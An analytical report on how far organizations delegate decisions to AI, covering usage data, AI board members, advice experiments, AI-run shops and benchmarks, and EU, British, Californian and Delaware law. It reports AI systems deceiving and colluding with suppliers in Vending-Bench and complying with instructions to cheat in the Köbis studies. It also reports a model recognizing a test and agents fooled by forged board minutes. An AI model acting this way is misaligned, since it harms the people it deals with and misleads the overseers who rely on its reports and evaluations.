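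For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, which is closer to measuring decision-making. Calculations and translations scored lowest, and websites, games and presentations scored among the highest. People may hand over a calculation completely, but it involves almost nothing to decide, as with the refund agent that applies a thirty-day rule. Building a website involves hundreds of small choices, most of which the owner is happy to leave to Claude.

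Claude's latitude also depended on the product. It was greater in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took thirteen rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code. The overall difference persisted when the model was the same. A company that replaces its staff's chat assistant with an agent may therefore delegate more without deciding to, even if the model doesn't change.

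People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations that matched tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also produced 1.34 times as much per turn.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of each occupation's work Claude already does, giving extra weight to automated use. According to TechInformed, computer programmers rank first at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, with data entry keyers at 67%. Customer service and data entry are full of operational decisions, while programming involves a good deal of design. Managers use Claude heavily, but seemingly not for management. They made up 23% of respondents to the survey in the June report, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. According to Fortune (2026), Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor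 Department's classification.

Data from other companies suggest that AI gives plenty of advice at every level. According to ChatGPT figures summarized by the Capgemini Research Institute, 58% of work-related messages involved either handling information or making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively. These activities were among the most frequent in nearly all occupations, from management to sales. Microsoft researchers analysed 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 and found that the AI mostly supplied information, wrote, taught and advised. But both products were chat assistants whose answers people read, so their logs would show mainly advice even if the same companies were delegating many decisions to AI elsewhere.

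### Ada, Aiden Insight and Ain

A well-known AI adviser at the top of a firm is Ada, at the American investment company General Atlantic. Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025) reported that the firm's chief executive, Bill Ford, told an audience in Davos in January 2025 that Ada was the non-voting "sixth member" of its five-person investment committee. Ada had analysed 45 years of the firm's investment memos, deals and deal outcomes. According to Capgemini, its judgments match the human team's 80–90% of the time, and Ford thought it could get a vote within ten years.

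The agreement rate is less informative than it seems. If the committee approves 85 of every 100 proposals, a system that approved everything would agree with it 85% of the time. Its meaning also depends on whether the members see Ada's view before they settle on their own. The 10–20% of cases where Ada and the committee differ are more informative, especially for seeing how often a member then changed her mind. If that happens regularly, Ada already has some real authority. A vote would add little to that authority, because under simple majority rule a sixth vote could at most turn a three-to-two decision into a tie.

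Two investment companies in Abu Dhabi have put AI in the boardroom. International Holding Company (IHC) appointed Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer to help directors with strategy, risk and compliance. In 2025, MGX introduced Ain, a voice-enabled observer that uses internal and outside data to support investment decisions. Ain's ability to speak may matter more than its observer title, since the executives Mintzberg studied strongly preferred conversation to reading. A system that can answer during a discussion is more likely to influence it than a report delivered the week before.

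Ada, Aiden Insight and Ain probably all do some analytical work. Ada has the clearest job, and it has a long record of past decisions and results to learn from. News coverage focused on their names and seats, which software doesn't need to do that work. MGX invests in AI companies and gains from making the technology look ready for the boardroom. Capgemini's 2026 account still describes Ada and Aiden Insight as non-voting and Ain as an observer, and it names no decision that any of them changed. Little about their later work is public.

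### Systems with a vote or an executive title

A few organizations have announced larger roles for AI. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that a program called VITAL had joined its board with a vote. It later described VITAL as an observer, since local law did not recognize a program as a director. But the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. That amounts to a veto, which is more power than one vote among several. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later credited VITAL with keeping the fund out of overhyped companies, though outsiders can hardly check this.

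NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named an AI system called Tang Yu rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in 2022. The company said the system's duties included streamlining workflows, improving the quality of tasks and providing data for decisions. Most of these duties are operational or managerial, so the title is very weak evidence that the company handed strategy to AI.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025 when it announced that a system called SKAI would sit on its board with a vote. Whether such a vote is legally valid is a separate question. One vote changes a decision only when the other directors are evenly or almost evenly split, and the announcement doesn't show that this has happened. Experimenters have given AI wider powers than any of these boards did, but only to run small shops.

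### Albania's AI minister

Diella has the highest post of any of these systems. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services, and Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement that September. He promised public tenders "100% free of corruption". The presidential decree left Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

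Almost a year later, Diella still did not have the promised authority. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that, according to Rama, Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. Helping to evaluate tenders is well short of awarding contracts. Meanwhile, according to Jakes in the *New York Times*, Diella had spoken at international conferences and become the face of Rama's campaign against corruption.

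In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced findings about procurement manipulation at the agency that built Diella, and two senior officials were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open when Diella completed a year in office. Rama continued to promote Diella in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September, presenting it as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

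The allegations concern people, and nothing in them suggests Diella rigged a tender. But they expose a weakness in the plan. Bovens and Zouridis found that when software takes over from caseworkers, discretion moves to the people who design the software. If Diella did score bids, the agency's staff could influence the results by adjusting the criteria, and a losing bidder might find that harder to prove than a bribe. Diella's role as a minister has so far been mostly publicity. Its practical work has been at the service desk, where a chatbot can save people time.

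### Two samples that lean in opposite directions

Logs count actions, and important decisions involve few actions. Suppose the retailer's refund agent makes five tool calls for each of 200,000 refunds a year, while the board asks a chatbot 200 questions about Portugal. The board's questions would make up about one in 5,000 records. If the directors adopted the chatbot's shortlist of countries, the chatbot's largest influence on the company that year would barely show in the data. A log also records that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether she read the plan. She may have formed her view of it from another AI system's summary.

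Announcements have the opposite bias. Companies rarely publicize an AI agent that handles refunds. Executives told Capgemini that they feared for their reputations, which suggests that a company whose board relies on AI has reason not to disclose it. An organization can also drop its AI director without announcing it. The famous cases therefore probably give AI an unusually bold formal role, but its influence on decisions in those cases may be no greater than elsewhere.

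It is therefore no surprise that the logs mostly record operational work while the announcements mostly concern boardrooms. Some of the evidence holds despite this objection. Even among organizations that sought publicity for using AI at the top, most did not give it a vote, and Diella had been promised power over tenders but not given it. If organizations commonly delegated strategic decisions, these cases should have shown it. The logs do show users approving more automatically as they gain experience, which is the growth in confidence that the bottom-up path relies on, but so far mainly in programming. They don't show whether an organization that delegates refunds goes on to delegate staffing plans.

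Some changes in authority appear in neither source. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. A reorganization can determine who decides what for years, but if a team loses its say over a budget as a result, that loss doesn't appear as a tool call.

The missing data on boards and committees would be easy to collect. General Atlantic could record each member's view of a deal before and after Ada's input, then check how the investments they disagreed on turned out.

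## What experiments show about delegation and advice

Experiments let researchers compare what people decide with and without AI, which they cannot do with surveys and logs. They have tested how AI advice changes high-level judgment, when people let a machine decide, and what happens when AI runs a business. Many of these experiments used models that are now at least two years old. How people react to advice probably changes slowly, but findings about the quality of the advice become outdated when the model does.

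### Managers who ask for advice

For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) recorded the views of nearly 300 managers and executives before and after they took advice. According to Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), each person saw a recent share-price chart for the chip-maker Nvidia and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half of them then put questions to ChatGPT while the other half talked to their peers, and everyone forecast again. General Atlantic could record views before and after advice from Ada in much the same way.

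The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while the people who had talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2. ChatGPT users also became more confident, but their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Discussion with peers improved accuracy. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise and that its detailed answers made people feel better informed than they were. In a group, somebody usually objects that the price has already risen too far.

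The experiment gives stronger evidence that ChatGPT changed managers' opinions than that it made their forecasts less accurate. All the forecasts were about one stock, Nvidia, so people who forecast on the same day were right or wrong together. If Nvidia had jumped the following month, the ChatGPT users' forecasts would have looked better. But a short conversation with a chatbot that had no inside knowledge changed experienced managers' forecasts and made them more confident in them. The advice-first path depends on AI having this kind of influence, which it had here even though the forecasts it influenced were less accurate.

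In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on decisions that, unlike a share-price forecast, affect the decision-maker's own company. They studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got an adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and the rest got a conventional business guide. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit.

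Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect from AI advice. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, but those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be 3.5%, which is hard to detect in the accounts of a few hundred small shops. A difference between subgroups is less certain than an average effect, but the study did find a good clue to the cause of this one. Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

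An adviser might suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product line to every kiosk owner who asks. An owner who knows her local market ignores two of those suggestions and profits from the third. The value of the advice therefore depended on the owner's own judgment. A board that defers to AI because it lacks that judgment is in the same position as the owners who lost money.

Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim studied the quality of the advice itself in a 2024 paper in *Strategy Science*. They had a language model write business plans for problems that start-ups in an accelerator (a training and funding programme) were working on, and people with investing experience rated these against the entrepreneurs' own plans. In another test, the model scored entries to a start-up competition, and they compared its scores with human judges' scores. The model did about as well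 as people at both writing and judging strategies.

Both tests used human opinion as the standard. Investors may prefer a fluent plan to a profitable one, and a model trained on a vast amount of persuasive writing should write fluently. The experiment shows that AI can produce a proposal that investors will consider, which is a form of influence, but it did not test the plans in a market.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), by Anil Doshi and colleagues, reports two studies that each compared language models' rankings of 60 business models with experts' rankings. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. Rankings that combined several language models, prompts and assumed roles came much closer to the experts'. A chief executive who asks one chatbot once gets the less reliable kind of answer, and she can't tell from it that a second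 attempt might have ranked the options differently.

### Automation bias

People who rely on a machine may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a recommendation despite other evidence in front of them that contradicts it. Both mistakes are forms of automation bias, which was a familiar problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed.

People's judgment can get worse as the AI advising them gets better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each application and more often took the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert, learned where it went wrong and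 improved. The more experienced recruiters drove the result.

Athey and colleagues' model predicts this pattern because it implies that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI to keep its people working. The experiment does not show that worse AI is better in general. A recruiter who never checks a system that is right nearly every time will do better than one who keeps overruling it, and systems have improved a great deal since 2022.

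How much checking is enough depends on the decision. Using the invented figures for the retailer again, suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. Checking a refund costs $4 of a clerk's time and saves at most $1 on average (2% of $50), so skipping the check is sensible. An unchecked acquisition carries an expected loss of $2 million (2% of $100 million), so a $400,000 review is worth paying for if it catches more than one mistake in five. A director who has seen the company's AI get thousands of small decisions right may check a takeover just as lightly, even though those decisions are weak evidence of how well it judges takeovers.

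### When people refuse the machine

The opposite tendency is also well established. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as MBA students' performance and could tie their pay to a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

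The same three researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that they performed better as a result.

That finding matters for who actually holds authority. Suppose the regional manager rejects a system that sets next month's staffing, but accepts it once she may change up to 5% of the shifts. She signs the plan and feels that it is hers, although the system chose at least 95% of it. These experiments were about forecasts, so applying them to staffing is an inference, but software designers know that an "edit" button makes people more comfortable.

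Other experiments have found no aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they called "algorithm appreciation". This was partly because the participants had not seen the algorithm fail. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. In the same year, Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less on tasks that seem subjective.

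These results appear to favour the bottom-up path. Strategy seems subjective, and executives are experienced and think highly of their own judgment, so they should resist AI more than a refund clerk does. But aversion also depends on seeing the AI make mistakes, and executives may see fewer of them. A clerk learns of a wrongly refused refund the same afternoon, when the customer complains, while a board may wait years to learn that a recommendation was bad, if it learns at all. Charter's finding that executives trusted AI over themselves more often than individual contributors did is consistent with this.

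The older algorithms also didn't explain themselves. They gave a number, which people could accept or reject. A chatbot gives reasons, answers objections and revises its recommendation on request, so it offers the limited control that overcame aversion to algorithms in Dietvorst's experiments, though people may feel they have more control than they do.

### Goals instead of instructions

How people delegate affects what they are willing to have done in their name. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, which made lying easy and profitable. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine report for them, which they instructed in different ways.

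| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

To cheat with a rule, a participant has to write an instruction such as "if the die shows two, report six". With the scale, she moves a dial towards profit and the machine determines what to report. She never has to state the lie, and can tell herself that she only asked for good results.

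In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and human agents or language models carried them out. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models usually complied, while the human agents mostly refused, even though refusing cost them money. Warnings reduced cheating most when they explicitly forbade it on the specific task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the compliance rates may not hold for newer models. The dial result should last longer because it reflects human choices.

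The stakes in the experiment were small, nobody checked the reports, and cheating took money only from a research budget, whereas managers have reputations and auditors to worry about. But the difference between a rule and a goal corresponds closely to the difference between levels of decision. A firm can give a refund agent rules, such as a thirty-day limit. Entering the Portuguese market depends on important facts that are not known in advance, so anyone who delegates that decision has to set a goal instead. Delegation higher up an organization therefore tends to rely on goals, which produced the most cheating in the experiment.

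### Chief executive of a simulated car maker

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 344 people each play the chief executive of a car company in a simulation of the American market. The human players were a mix of students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Players designed cars, set prices and managed production, aiming for the highest possible market value without being dismissed by a virtual board.

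GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including product design and profitability, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had tuned the company closely to the conditions it knew, and did badly when a sudden shock changed them, such as a pandemic-like collapse in demand. The top students kept more slack and lasted longer. The best of the bankers failed in much the same way as GPT-4o.

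The researchers' *Harvard Business Review* title says that AI could "(mostly)" outperform human chief executives, but much of this depends on the game. It reported results after every round, so players could try a price, see what happened and try another. As argued earlier, real boards lack this feedback. A simulation also sets the options in advance, so the player cannot decide that the company should leave the car business and lease batteries. GPT-4o is long out of date, and a current model might cope better with shocks, but a better score in the same game would still come from a setting that differs from a real board's in these two ways.

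### Shops run by AI

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks in mid-2025. The agent, named Claudius, managed stock, prices and customer orders. According to IntuitionLabs, it lost money at first, partly because of a badly judged discount scheme. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

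For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and appointed an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to supervise it. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting for an order. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit than before.

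Cash ran on the same kind of model as Claudius and was lenient in the same way. A separate approver does little good unless it has different interests or knowledge from the proposer, and two copies of one model with different job titles hardly differ in either. A firm that adds an AI manager to check its AI clerks may therefore get approvals that add no independent judgment.

A version of the shop at the Wall Street Journal's offices, also with an AI chief executive, went worse. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. Journalists had set out to break it. One of them forged the minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers, and the agents, which had handled the trading adequately until then, accepted the document and gave the stock away. A human manager might also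 believe forged minutes, but would probably check with a director before giving away stock.

These shops were too small and too odd for comparing models, so Andon Labs built a simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has left at the end. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. In late September 2026, the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515. Models had already far exceeded the human baseline of $844 on the original version. But Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the new version could make about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance.

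General ability does not determine the ranking. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 $10,537, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Fable had recognized the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

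Fable was partly right, since the test does include suppliers who cheat and go bust. Its low score is weak evidence of how it would run a real machine, where few suppliers do either. The high scores are open to the same doubt, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may take more risks, or behave better, than it would with real money.

More worryingly, all three models Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier competition between machines on the same street, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

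Andon Labs had told the models to make as much money as possible, and no one had told them to cheat. An owner who delegated a real business this way would be like Köbis's participants who turned the dial towards profit, except that she might not expect the lies. The rate of deception could be lower with real suppliers, because the suppliers in this test were simulated and at least one model has suspected this.

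Vending-Bench, usually described as a test of running a business, gives the AI its product, location and goal. That leaves the AI with operational decisions about ordering, pricing and haggling, and some managerial ones about how to use the budget. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up real businesses themselves and compete to make the most profit.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, which Andon Labs published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. The models could create helper agents but could not get human help. Every business had to offer something customers could not get from a chatbot, deliver it within a day and avoid contacting strangers to sell it.

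All fifteen businesses lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing, so a model that opened five bank accounts and did nothing else would have lost less.

The ranking therefore measured how little the models spent. Most new businesses run by people also lose money in their first 77 hours, and a ban on approaching customers makes sales even harder. The trial does show that current models can set up a real business and spend money on it without supervision. Three days is too short to tell whether they choose good businesses. A long enough trial would take months, and the models tested would have been replaced by the time it ended.

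### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Research laboratories must decide which problems to work on and then how to spend a limited budget on the problem they choose. Choosing the problem is closer to strategy, while spending the budget is a managerial job, like drawing up a staffing plan. Two tests from 2026 measure AI on these jobs separately, and AI did far better at spending the budget than at choosing the problem.

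*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts, some recently from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford, worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

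Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model with that advantage would reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is real but could be modest. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human. Efficiency among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

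Experts were still better at recognizing when a difference is only noise, a skill any manager needs. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human ones.

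The tasks came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks and left models to build their own measure of progress, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. Chance could explain the drop, since there were so few tasks, and the experts had not done the tasks without the score. Still, the drop is consistent with AI's advantage depending partly on frequent feedback.

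*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, such as deception and flattery. Public tests already existed to measure success on each. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Humans contributed by choosing the problems and the tests, but giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

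*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which research is worth doing. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals that Claude had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

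The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs, it could reach nearly 60% by luck. The scores of all the other models in the August test were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

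Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also did worse when both proposals answered the same question, because they gave too much weight to how neatly each answered it and too little to whether it was good research. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. A board comparing three countries to expand into is also choosing between answers to one question. A model with this bias would favour the proposal that best answered the board's question, even if the board had asked the wrong one.

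The two tests also differ in how they score a choice. TasteVal uses what happened when somebody ran the experiment, while TASTE uses whether an experienced person agrees. Agreement is a weak standard here, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. The 77% comes from the pairs that the filter kept, where one researcher already saw a clear winner. When a model's choice differs from the label, the model could be wrong, or its choice could be better than the researchers'. A laboratory could test this by carrying out some of the proposals that the model picked and some that the researchers picked, then comparing the results. That would take perhaps a year and a good deal of money, but a laboratory can run dozens of projects at once, whereas a retailer can't enter dozens of countries like Portugal to test a model's advice.

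## What the law lets an organization hand over

Neither Europe nor America has a general law on which decisions an organization may give to AI. Privacy and AI rules protect the people an organization makes decisions about, while company law governs who runs it. These rules could favour the advice-first path by making it harder to let software refuse a loan than to let it advise the board on lending policy. In the European Union, they do this only for a limited class of operational decisions, which leaves out most, such as stock orders and delivery routes. Britain and California are more permissive.

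### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a refund on a $60 kettle would probably rarely be serious enough to count.

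The rule has three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for a lender to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one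 because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer with too low a score in almost all cases, so the score had real authority even though the bank kept formal authority. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

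The Court did not set a threshold. If loan officers refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the case looks like SCHUFA's, but at 700 nobody can be sure. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether officers defer to an accurate score or study each file and reach the same answer. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court didn't have to examine that difference because it relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores.

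According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data-protection commissioner extended the reasoning beyond credit on the day of the ruling, to AI systems that help prepare human decisions. The same reasoning could cover software that ranks job applicants if recruiters hardly ever look below the top ten.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), disagreement had delayed a vote, and the proposal was still before the EU's legislators on 1 July 2026.

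### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Apart from AI in regulated products, these are specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *Annex III*, which lists these uses, includes credit scoring of individuals, hiring, and some ordinary management, such as allocating tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A staffing system that gives the retailer's best salespeople the busiest shifts would therefore probably be high-risk, but one that only forecasts customer numbers and lets the regional manager choose who works probably would not.

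Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Awareness is a modest requirement, since a loan officer can know about automation bias and still approve cases too quickly to check them properly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that supply AI and those that use it.

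None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover stand-alone uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the most consequential change in the package. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements.

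Having a human approve an AI system's output does not exempt the system from the EU's high-risk rules, which cover systems that advise as well as those that decide. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on what the system is for. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. In an example on the Commission's *Essential Services* page, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's claim for care benefits, even though the official decides. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as the claimant's age is exempt.

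The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the Court can settle what the Act means.

### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British lender can now automate loan refusals without fitting them into one of the old exceptions, but it must still tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The tighter restriction now applies only to significant decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data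 (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

Under the new British text, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so a person's signature alone may not count as meaningful involvement.

In California, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must notify the person affected, let them opt out (with exceptions) and give them access to information about how it used the technology. Businesses already using such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown (2026). StateScoop lists lending, housing, employment, education and health care among the decisions covered. But California's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under a federal financial-privacy act,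 so the rules will not cover every loan.

A business can avoid the Californian rules altogether by involving a human reviewer. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, the reviewer must be able to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. A loan officer could do all this and still refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. The Californian rules wouldn't cover the score, because they depend on what the reviewer does. Under SCHUFA the score might still be the decision, because the Court looked at how strongly refusals followed scores.

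### Who may run a Delaware company

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed by or under the direction of a board, and each director must be a natural person. Committees that exercise the board's powers also consist of directors. A Delaware company therefore could not give software the kind of board vote that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced, though it could have an AI observer.

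The words "under the direction of" still let a board delegate many decisions. Boards don't approve refunds, and they may let executives, or software the executives choose, act within limits. The board itself must approve a merger agreement, but section 141 does not require it to vote on entering a new market such as Portugal. Courts hold that directors may not abdicate their role, but no one knows how much a board could leave to AI before a judge called it abdication.

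The section also lets a company's charter transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons". Delaware law treats a company as a person, but not software, so a charter could in theory name a company that lets an AI make the decisions. No court seems to have ruled on such an arrangement. Section 141, last amended in 2020, doesn't mention AI.

The law restricts formal delegation to AI more tightly at the top of an organization than at the bottom. Article 22 has three exceptions, while the rule that directors must be human has none. Advice from AI is restricted more tightly at the bottom, since a credit score needs a legal justification in Europe and a chatbot's advice to a board generally does not.

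### May directors rely on AI?

Section 141 fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, or on advice from any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert. Whether AI output qualifies probably depends on how it reaches the board.

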